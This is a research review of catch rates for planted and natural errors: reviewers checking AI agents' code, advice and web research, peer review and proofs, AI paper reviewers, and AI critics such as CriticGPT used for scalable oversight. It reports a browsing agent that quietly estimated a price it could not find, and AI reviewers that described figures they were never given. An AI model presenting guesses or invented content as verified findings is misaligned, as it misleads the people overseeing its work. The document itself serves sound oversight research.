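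| Tufano and colleagues | Professional developers | 24 program reviews | Describing the problem | 50% (median per review) |
| Kaufman and Murali (natural errors) | 86 programmers | About 360 verdicts | Answering "incorrect" | 49% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the errors differed in difficulty and the rates depend on what counts as a catch. Most of the errors that Tufano and colleagues planted made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants named the error in 38% of the flawed advice, but they asked for a change to the flawed paragraph 43% of the time. When the researchers later revealed each error, participants said they had noticed 50% of them, though hindsight may have inflated that figure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants recognised four more defects than they fixed, so counting recognised defects as catches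 would raise the rate from 39% to 45%.

The 49% in the last row may well be a worse result than the 39%, because a programmer who tossed a coin would score 50%. Kaufman and Murali's participants had some skill, since they rejected only 26% of the correct assertions. The two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, roughly half that of the experts who checked video scores.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

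*Looks Fine to Me* gives the most detailed account of how people miss errors. Participants could read the requirements, edit and run the agent's code, and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass a set of tests before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily found the defects that made tests fail, but these were hard to ignore. A comment beside the failed tests pointed out the problem, and participants could not move on until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, which the tests did not reveal.

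| Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Keeps a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Keeps a person's first-listed waitlist request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
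| Ignores refunds on a bill | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

All six defects are small slips in short functions, and the researchers did not learn from their pilot how much the defects would differ in difficulty. The refund defect may have been easiest because most people know what a refund should do to a bill. The merging defect appears only when one class starts at the exact moment another ends. If participants had caught the refund defect as rarely as the merging defect, the overall rate would have been 28% instead of 39%. A different six defects could easily have changed the rate by 10 points.

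### Checks that could not expose the defect

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they had done some checking beyond the required tests. But many of these checks would have given the same result with or without the defect.

The billing function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The defective version also leaves out refunds. This error might not show up when a participant reruns the example supplied with the task or tests a cancelled charge, which the function handles correctly. But a participant who enters a $30 charge and a $30 refund would get a total of $30 instead of zero.

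The researchers traced what participants did in each case. The 43 misses break down like this:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

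Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence that could expose it, and in only 2 of the other 36. This is the largest difference in the study, but it doesn't prove that better tests alone would have helped, because a participant who thinks of the right test has usually already understood what could go wrong. One researcher also did most of the classification, so the category boundaries are approximate.

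One participant working on the tags noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed case, and saw the function fail. Another ran the example and the required tests, and when both passed, assumed the code was right. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents at work and found that some also treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

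How often participants caught Kaufman and Murali's wrong assertions also depended on the kind of check required. One of their functions should return the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it builds its own list of shared elements but doesn't remove duplicates. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns 1, but the assertion compares that result with 1, 1 and reports an error. Only 10% of participants rejected this assertion. To see the problem, a reader has to think of a list with a repeated element.

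By contrast, 75% rejected a wrong assertion that left out the requirement that all inputs be whole numbers. Readers could find that error by checking the assertion for each requirement. When Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud, those who relied on a general feeling that an assertion seemed right or wrong were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases.

### Time and confidence

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, which people who missed the defect didn't have to do. The gap was smaller for Kaufman and Murali's participants, who only had to give a verdict. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. On correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about the same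 time.

More time wouldn't necessarily let people catch nearly everything. Someone who already suspects an error keeps working to confirm it, so spending longer can be a result of noticing the error as well as a cause. Among the programmers who thought aloud, most of those who built an example to show that an assertion failed did so to confirm an earlier suspicion. Extra time also didn't make up for defects that were hard to catch, since participants spent longer on the merging task than on the billing task and caught far fewer defects.

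Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied much quicker decisions. While 55 students wrote a Java program, a code-completion tool sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as `count--` (subtract one) where the student needed `count++` (add one). Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing Tab also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Much of this is automatic, because a student who accepts everything also accepts every wrong line. Students who looked at suggestions longer before acting tended to accept fewer wrong ones, but the correlation was only −0.26.

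Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Kaufman and Murali found that confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion or the verdict was right. A company that sent only low-confidence judgements to a second reviewer would therefore leave most of these errors in place.

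Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of 5, for the defect they caught. But these ratings are useful only for comparisons within the same person, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

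### Knowledge, short reviews and hard bugs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers caught a far larger share of the silent defects than beginners did, but the comparison included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which is worrying because a coding agent lets them produce programs they cannot evaluate.

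Kaufman and Murali, however, found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions improved accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because most of Kaufman and Murali's participants already had at least moderate Python skills, and the study deliberately used simple functions that need no specialist knowledge. Accuracy may depend on whether a reviewer knows the particular thing that the error violates, and years of programming are only a rough proxy for that.

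OpenAI's contractors fit this explanation. McAleese and colleagues drew them from the people who produced ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, they caught far fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. After reading the reviews, the researchers gave three reasons, starting with the one they thought most important:

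1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments, than the models did.
2. They sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to find.

The order of these three reasons is a judgement, because no experiment separated their effects. The first partly restates the problem, since people who find fewer bugs have less to write about, but it could still be a real cause if reviewers stop once they have found something worth reporting. The second is easier to act on. Contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. They apparently accepted some reviews they lacked the knowledge to do, and a company could assign those to someone else.

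### Advice and web research that look reasonable

Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues needed no specialist knowledge to find the planted errors. They only had to carefully compare each piece of advice, about 200 words long, with the requirements shown beside it. In one scenario, a user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommends one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants who got the advice straight away still named only 38% of such errors.

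For other participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then followed their answers. They read the advice for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the first group. They also named fewer errors (30%), though that difference could be due to chance. Within this group, participants named 23% of the errors in the parts of the advice that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of the errors elsewhere. When a paragraph followed their preference on one point, they may have assumed its other points were settled too.

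Errors that reviewers can find only by checking another source are probably even harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues also planted factual errors, which contradicted a linked source but broke none of the user's requirements. Six participants identified the broken requirement they were shown, and only one identified the factual error. The researchers therefore dropped factual errors from the main study, so its 38% figure covers only broken requirements.

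A reviewer has even more to check when an agent has worked through many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company, on an agent that operates a web browser. The errors occurred naturally. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

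In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The agent did visit sensible websites in a sensible order, but it made an error in carrying out one of the steps. As with the billing function that passes its tests, the reviewers relied on something true that had no bearing on the error.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants' overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with a plain record of the agent's steps. Judging from the reported accuracies and confidence ratings, they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new display, they were also more confident about the wrong answers they accepted,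 at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

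## How often are planted errors caught in proofs and scientific papers?

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts well before AI researchers planted them in model output. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers from the journal's database. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 people returned a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference.

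### Training referees

A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested whether training helps reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers about randomised trials. They also removed the original authors' names and changed the titles. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that about 600 reviewers read the first paper and found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

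One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a training package by post, and a third had no training. All three groups reviewed the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

| Group | Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Training package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
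| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit had disappeared by the third paper, because the remaining difference was not significant after adjusting for reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more than the trained ones, either through practice or because they found the third paper easier. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of the medical evidence, reports a difference of 0.55 of an error, evidently from the third paper, and describes the evidence as weak. Even if that effect is real, the trained reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

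Reviewers were better at recognizing that a paper should be rejected than at listing its errors. Among untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 84% after the workshop and 92% after the training package. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, in which case the catch rate understates what they could have found. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them reported the most commonly caught error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with over 60% of those who rejected the paper.

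However, a paper with nine major errors is much easier to reject than one with a single major error. Suppose a referee has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one of nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. If the paper has only one, the referee misses it 71% of the time. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not normally send its reviewers such poor papers, so the high rejection rates are little comfort. (A few reviewers also looked up the original articles. Some then assumed the paper must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted it and searched harder.)

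### Where readers of proofs look

Mathematical proofs should allow a cleaner test, because whether a step is false doesn't depend on anyone's views about good research practice. In a 2003 study by Annie and John Selden, eight undergraduates judged whether four arguments in number theory were valid proofs. Without help, they did no better than chance.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reviews that study and other evidence on why proofs are hard to check. When Keith Weber tested successful undergraduates in 2010, few accepted arguments from examples, which counts against the explanation that students think a few examples are enough to prove a theorem. Many did accept invalid deductive arguments. Some students also accept a proof of the converse. For instance, they might accept a proof that if n is even then n² is even, when the theorem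 says that if n² is even then n is even.

Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they checked proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulae than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were working out how each line followed from the one before.

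Proofs often leave that connection unstated. A proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n might say, "n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8." A reader has to notice that this step needs a justification, work out which one the writer had in mind, and decide whether it is true. The step is fine if the writer was relying on the two even numbers being consecutive, but not if the writer believed that the product of any two even numbers is divisible by 8.

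Even mathematicians don't always go through all of this. In a 2008 study, Weber saw some accept a step after trying examples or making an informal argument. Such checks would often work, but they would miss the planted error in the proof about 24, because every example supports the step's conclusion.

Telling people to check a proof may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid. The readers' eye movements differed very little between the two tasks.

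### When mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden said that mathematicians, unlike the students in their study, agree to a remarkable degree about whether a proof is valid, but they did not test any mathematicians. When Weber showed the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, they were unanimous about only two. One mathematician disagreed with the majority on another argument, and two disagreed on the remaining one.

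Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a larger study found the same problem. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The respondents disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular fault.

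*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports an interview study in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments. They judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a student or a fellow mathematician had written them. A reader may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt about a missing justification but expect a student to supply it.

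Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement than these results might suggest. They asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs, but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Disagreement seems most likely when an argument is unusual or leaves something out.

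A false statement with a counterexample is therefore a safer planted error than a missing justification. Medical papers have no counterexamples in this sense, but researchers can plant breaches of a published standard instead. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial of training for young doctors, planted ten errors in each manuscript by breaking guidelines for reporting medical studies.

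### AI reviewers of scientific papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 713 altered copies of papers from a machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had rewritten passages in each copy so that a key claim no longer held, and the researchers had filtered out trivial edits. Each tested model then ranked the passages it judged most likely to contain a serious error.

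GPT-5 did best. It named the planted error within its first three guesses in 19.2% of the copies and within its first ten in 39.1%. The other four models found it within three guesses in 12.6–16.3% of copies. Within ten, only DeepSeek's model came close to GPT-5, at 35.2%, and the remaining three found it in 20–23%.

A referee who used such a list would have to check a lot of sound text. With three guesses per paper, GPT-5 flags about 16 passages for each planted error it finds. With seven more guesses per paper, it finds one more planted error for roughly every 35 additional passages. Some of the flagged passages may contain errors that were already in the paper, although Xi and colleagues made this less likely by choosing papers that had passed peer review.

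In other tests, the AI writes an ordinary review and researchers check whether it mentions the planted error. This is closer to how people use AI reviewers, but it is also harder, because a review has to cover many things besides errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents a reviewer that keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak, invalid or still to be checked. If the introduction claims that a method works across many domains, for example, the system can return to that claim when it finds that the experiments cover only one. Its reviews identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival system, so the log probably helps.

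In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers and left the contradicting evidence in place, so that a reviewer could find each error by comparing the relevant passages or figures. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for a normal review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the numbers, claims and figures.

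Catch rates varied widely by type of error. Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot within one sentence. Neither model caught any reversed trends under the normal instructions, even though the tables still showed the true direction. Giving the models the papers' figures lowered their catch rates but raised the scores they gave. When the models had no figures, half of their reviews still described some.

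Pixtral's lead over Qwen is less certain than the low overall rate. Pixtral proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them. A person who rechecked 63 of those judgements agreed with 92% of them, but this doesn't rule out that Pixtral is better at catching the kind of error it proposes. Both models were old by 2026, and stronger ones do much better.

### Instructions, tools and types of error

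Zubeldia and colleagues audited twelve systems. The table gives the share of planted errors that four of them caught, first in astrophysics papers and then in machine learning papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numerics | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47%, 53% | 80%, 91% | 74%, 78% | 82%, 84% | 71%, 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18%, 58% | 80%, 91% | 76%, 91% | 73%, 84% | 61%, 81% |
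| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27%, 60% | 91%, 87% | 71%, 71% | 56%, 76% | 61%, 73% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9%, 16% | 42%, 42% | 19%, 24% | 44%, 56% | 29%, 34% |

The two versions of Claude Code had the same model and tools. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent just read the astrophysics papers and replied. Given detailed instructions on what to check, it wrote and ran 21 programs to test calculations, and its overall catch rate more than doubled. A system can therefore have a low catch rate because it didn't look for errors, even if it was able to find them. The same may be true of Alharbi's models, although their rate was still low when he told them to check.

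Shorter instructions sometimes work better. GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors with the full 978-line instructions and 69% with a concise version, which almost matched Skepthical, a system that uses several models and a much more elaborate procedure. On the machine learning papers, the concise version did slightly worse than the full one.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch in both fields for most of the capable systems. To notice that a paper misreports a source, a reviewer has to know the source or look it up. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, and in astrophysics it caught many more of these errors than any other system. Claude Code could also have retrieved the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage. More of the errors there, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, could be caught with general knowledge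 alone, and the models' recall of the literature also seemed better than in astrophysics.

Blatant errors were generally easier to catch than subtle ones, but the choice of system mattered more than how subtle the error was. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two smaller open models that other researchers had built to review papers caught under 3% of all errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for.

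### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review clean copies of the papers. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false, except for the two small open models. On the machine learning papers, the rates were mostly below 10%, but single models with detailed instructions reached 11.5–22.7%.

These percentages divide false criticisms by all the criticisms the reviewer made, whereas the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory divides false alarms by the number of sound items. The percentage can therefore rise even when the reviewer makes fewer false criticisms. With a one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the clean machine learning papers, of which 12 were false (9%). With detailed instructions, it made 69, of which nine were false (13%).

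Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Referees should therefore be especially careful with an AI review's mathematical objections, even though the same systems catch most planted mathematical errors. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which criticisms were false. This could favour Skepthical, whose objections had already passed the same kind of check.

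### Finding the invalid step

*FaithSieve* (2026) separately measures whether a system can tell that a proof is flawed and whether it can locate the error. The system receives a proof divided into steps and must answer either "correct" or the number of the first step that makes the proof unreliable. Binary accuracy requires only recognizing that the proof is flawed, while exact accuracy also requires the right step. For the proof about 24 with the false rule in step 3, an answer of "step 4" would count as correct for binary accuracy but wrong for exact accuracy.

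The best models can now find errors in research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. A model that checked each proof as a whole found the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. In the two it missed, the error was a false mathematical claim outside the model's knowledge, presented within an argument that looked rigorous. A stricter method, which made the model justify each step and trace any outside result to its source, rejected all ten invalid proofs. The difference is only two proofs, but the explanation is plausible. Systems that checked citations had similar trouble with claims that were outside their knowledge and that they didn't look up.

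A single false assertion in a proof is dangerous because every step after it can be sound. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that such an error may be completely invisible on the surface. A smooth argument is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct, for models as well as for people.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. If an accepted proof adds no unproved assumptions, it has no invalid steps, so nobody needs to measure how often reviewers would catch one. A persuasive explanation can't change the result either, because Lean ignores comments. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests AI judges, which may be fooled, on flawed Lean proofs that include comments defending the mistake or are made very long to look sophisticated, among others.

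Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, though, and must be translated before Lean can check them. *FaithSieve* investigates whether formal checks can provide evidence about where the first error is. That evidence depends on what the translation includes. Suppose a system translates only the conclusion of the flawed step 3, that the product is divisible by 8 when n is odd. This conclusion is true, so Lean can confirm it with a different proof, and the false reason goes unnoticed. To expose the error, the system must also translate the rule that the product of any two even numbers is divisible by 8. Lean can then confirm that 2 × 6 is a counterexample.

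Stricter formats don't remove every dispute either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check proofs in a simple formal notation. Some proofs contained randomly planted errors, while others were written by models and contained natural errors. The model-written proofs were harder to grade because they often broke the rules of the notation in unusual ways while remaining arguably correct in spirit.

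Lean also cannot check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose somebody reverses the subtraction in the theorem about 24 and writes "24 divides n − n³ for every odd natural number n". In ordinary mathematics this is equivalent to the original, because only the sign changes. But in Lean, n − n³ is 0 for every natural number n, just as 3 − 5 was in the *FormalRx* example. Since 24 divides 0, Lean accepts a very short proof that would also work for even numbers, even though the real value for n = 2 is −6, which is not divisible by 24.

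A reviewer of a machine-checked proof can skip the steps but still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. Reviewers can miss errors planted there, just as they can miss errors elsewhere. The flawed translations that Wang and colleagues produced all contain errors of this kind.

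## Does an AI critique help people catch more errors?

In the few direct comparisons, people generally caught more errors with an AI critic's comments than without them. Two OpenAI studies, from 2022 and 2024, introduced this comparison to AI research. They are part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge alone. The models they used are now very old, so the studies' designs matter more than their exact figures.

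### Summaries with a hidden flaw

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list flaws in summaries because they expected the effect of help to be easiest to measure on this task. Their critic was a language model trained to imitate criticisms written by people from the same workforce as the reviewers. It also wrote the model-written summaries. To get a larger effect, the researchers chose source texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, which were longer than those in the critic's training data.

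The critic generated its eight comments on each summary with varying amounts of randomness so that they would differ. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by a score, which was the model's estimate of how likely a person was to judge the comment valid and helpful. Assisted reviewers saw the comments and their scores. They could ignore a comment, or click on it to copy it into their own list and then edit it.

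Published samples show that the critic's work was uneven. One summary, about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, misspells "principles" as "principals". After duplicates were removed, all five remaining comments were about that word. Three gave the right correction and scored between 0.58 and 0.73, while two wrongly proposed adding a letter and scored about 0.15 or less. Another summary contains an error that a reader could easily miss. It says Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and the critic objected that the article doesn't claim this.

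Here are the main results:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries whose planted flaw the reviewer caught | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries that received any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Each of the two catch rates has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point difference between them has a standard error of about 7 points. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points.

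The last two rows show why the study needed planted flaws. The critic had to describe a flaw in every summary, even a perfect one, so reviewers may have judged the model-written summaries more harshly because they accepted bad comments. That cannot explain why they caught more of the planted flaws, which were known to be real.

*FindTheFlaws* cites the 2022 study as finding that reviewers identified about 50% more flaws with AI help. That figure is based on the number of criticisms, and the largest increase was in minor ones, although reviewers also reported more major and critical flaws. The rise from 27% to 45% is better evidence because the writers of the misleading summaries had aimed for severe flaws.

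Assisted reviewers wrote more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones, because they wrote more criticisms overall and the share that were valid stayed about the same. The figures in the table imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. For a company that uses the criticisms to train a model, the extra valid ones may still outweigh the extra invalid ones.

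### Where the extra catches came from

Assisted reviewers copied most of their criticisms directly from the critic and edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. They copied about as many criticisms as unassisted reviewers wrote in total. Assisted reviewers took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more criticisms, and each additional one added about a minute.

An earlier trial varied the number of comments. Reviewers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no comments, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and they took about six minutes in each case. The first four comments helped them find 0.32 more flaws per summary, and the next four another 0.25, though reviewers would presumably stop reading the comments carefully if the list became long enough.

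An assisted catch rate depends on both the critic and the reviewer. Suppose the critic mentions a share m of the planted flaws. Reviewers report a share a of the flaws that it mentions, and they find a share u of the others by themselves. Then

assisted catch rate = m × a + (1 − m) × u

A catch rate of 45% could come from a weak critic whose correct comments reviewers always accept, or from a much better critic whose correct comments they often reject. If reviewers find 27% of the flaws that the critic doesn't mention, as they did without help, and report every flaw that it does mention, the critic needs to mention only 25% of the flaws to produce this rate. If they report only 60% of the flaws that it mentions, it needs to mention 55%. These cases call for different remedies, so a study should also record how often the critic's comments include the planted flaw.

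An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that the quality of the critic limited how much critiques helped. In that experiment, people compared answers instead of listing flaws, and the researchers treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. A single rater became significantly more accurate with criticisms written by people, but improved only slightly with the model's, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

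The models were also better at picking the worse of two summaries than at describing a flaw that would lead a person to the same choice, and larger models did not narrow this gap. A critic like this can help reviewers only with the flaws it can describe, which are fewer than those it can detect.

OpenAI acknowledged when it published the study that summarisation isn't hard for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques might help more on difficult work, where reviewers often fail alone and so have more to gain, but they might help less if reviewers are less able to tell which of the critic's comments are right.

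### Programmers with a pre-filled review

McAleese and colleagues studied a task that experienced programmers find hard, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. Both AI critics, CriticGPT and a prompted ChatGPT, caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone, and raters preferred the critics' reviews of this code in more than 80% of comparisons.

To test whether people and AI critics work well together, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

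The main evaluation of contractors working with CriticGPT used natural errors that an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's code, rather than planted bugs. These teams' reviews were much more comprehensive than those of contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. The teams balanced comprehensiveness against these problems better than CriticGPT alone did, even when McAleese and colleagues adjusted the length of its reviews.

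The teams' comprehensive reviews are weak evidence that the contractors understood the code better with help, because the form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's review. A contractor who did nothing would have submitted a review as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, whereas a reviewer who did nothing in the 2022 study would have submitted an empty list. The fall in invented flaws is more informative, because it could happen only if contractors recognised some of the false comments and removed or corrected them.

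Raters' overall preferences on the natural errors tell a similar story:

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first review | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so the more usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Even so, both CriticGPT and the teams clearly did better than contractors alone, since equally good reviews would score 50%. The difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is too small to show whether adding a contractor made CriticGPT's reviews better or worse overall.

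The study therefore gives a clearer answer about reviews than about catch rates. A contractor with a critic produces a better review than a contractor without one, but most of the improvement seems to come from the critic, and the contractor's main contribution is to filter its comments. That contribution is expensive if it takes anything like the 50 minutes that contractors spent on a review of their own. It is still worth having if false comments would otherwise enter the training data of the next model. (In a separate test on competition problems, critics gave contractors no significant help.)

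### Critics trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs both to train and to test CriticGPT. They trained it with RLHF, as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but the contractors rated reviews of programs, and most of those programs contained a planted bug.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same underlying model, and CriticGPT then received less additional training. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models to see how quickly the number of missed bugs falls as models get larger. Extrapolating roughly, they estimated that ChatGPT's initial training would need about 30 times as much computing power for it to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did, even when CriticGPT didn't use the search method that produced its longer reviews.

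This estimate overstates CriticGPT's ability because the bugs in the test came from the same process as the bugs in its training data, so it could have learned what sort of bug contractors tend to plant. The natural errors are a fairer test, and CriticGPT also did better on them. Without the search method, it wrote more comprehensive reviews with fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

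McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on reviews of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less when they had no description of a known bug, which left the reward model with inconsistent ratings to learn from.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Planted bugs made up most of the training data, so the critics trained without them may also have had fewer examples overall and fewer with a serious bug. The result also comes from automated tests in which GPT-4 took the place of human raters. The drop was so severe that the researchers didn't collect human ratings. Still, the result is some of the best evidence for planting errors, because the critics trained with planted bugs also became better at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

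### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues then used CriticGPT to look for errors that raters had missed. They had it review a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rated the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

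The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it doesn't show that the critique made raters four times as good at noticing errors. Suppose that 1,000 answers have a "flawless" rating and CriticGPT reports a problem in 300 of them. Raters who checked those 300 with critiques would lower the ratings of 72 (24%). Raters who checked all 1,000 without critiques would lower the ratings of 60 (6%). With critiques, raters would have far fewer answers to check but would find only a fifth more problems. If CriticGPT had reported problems in just 100 answers, raters would have lowered only 24 ratings.

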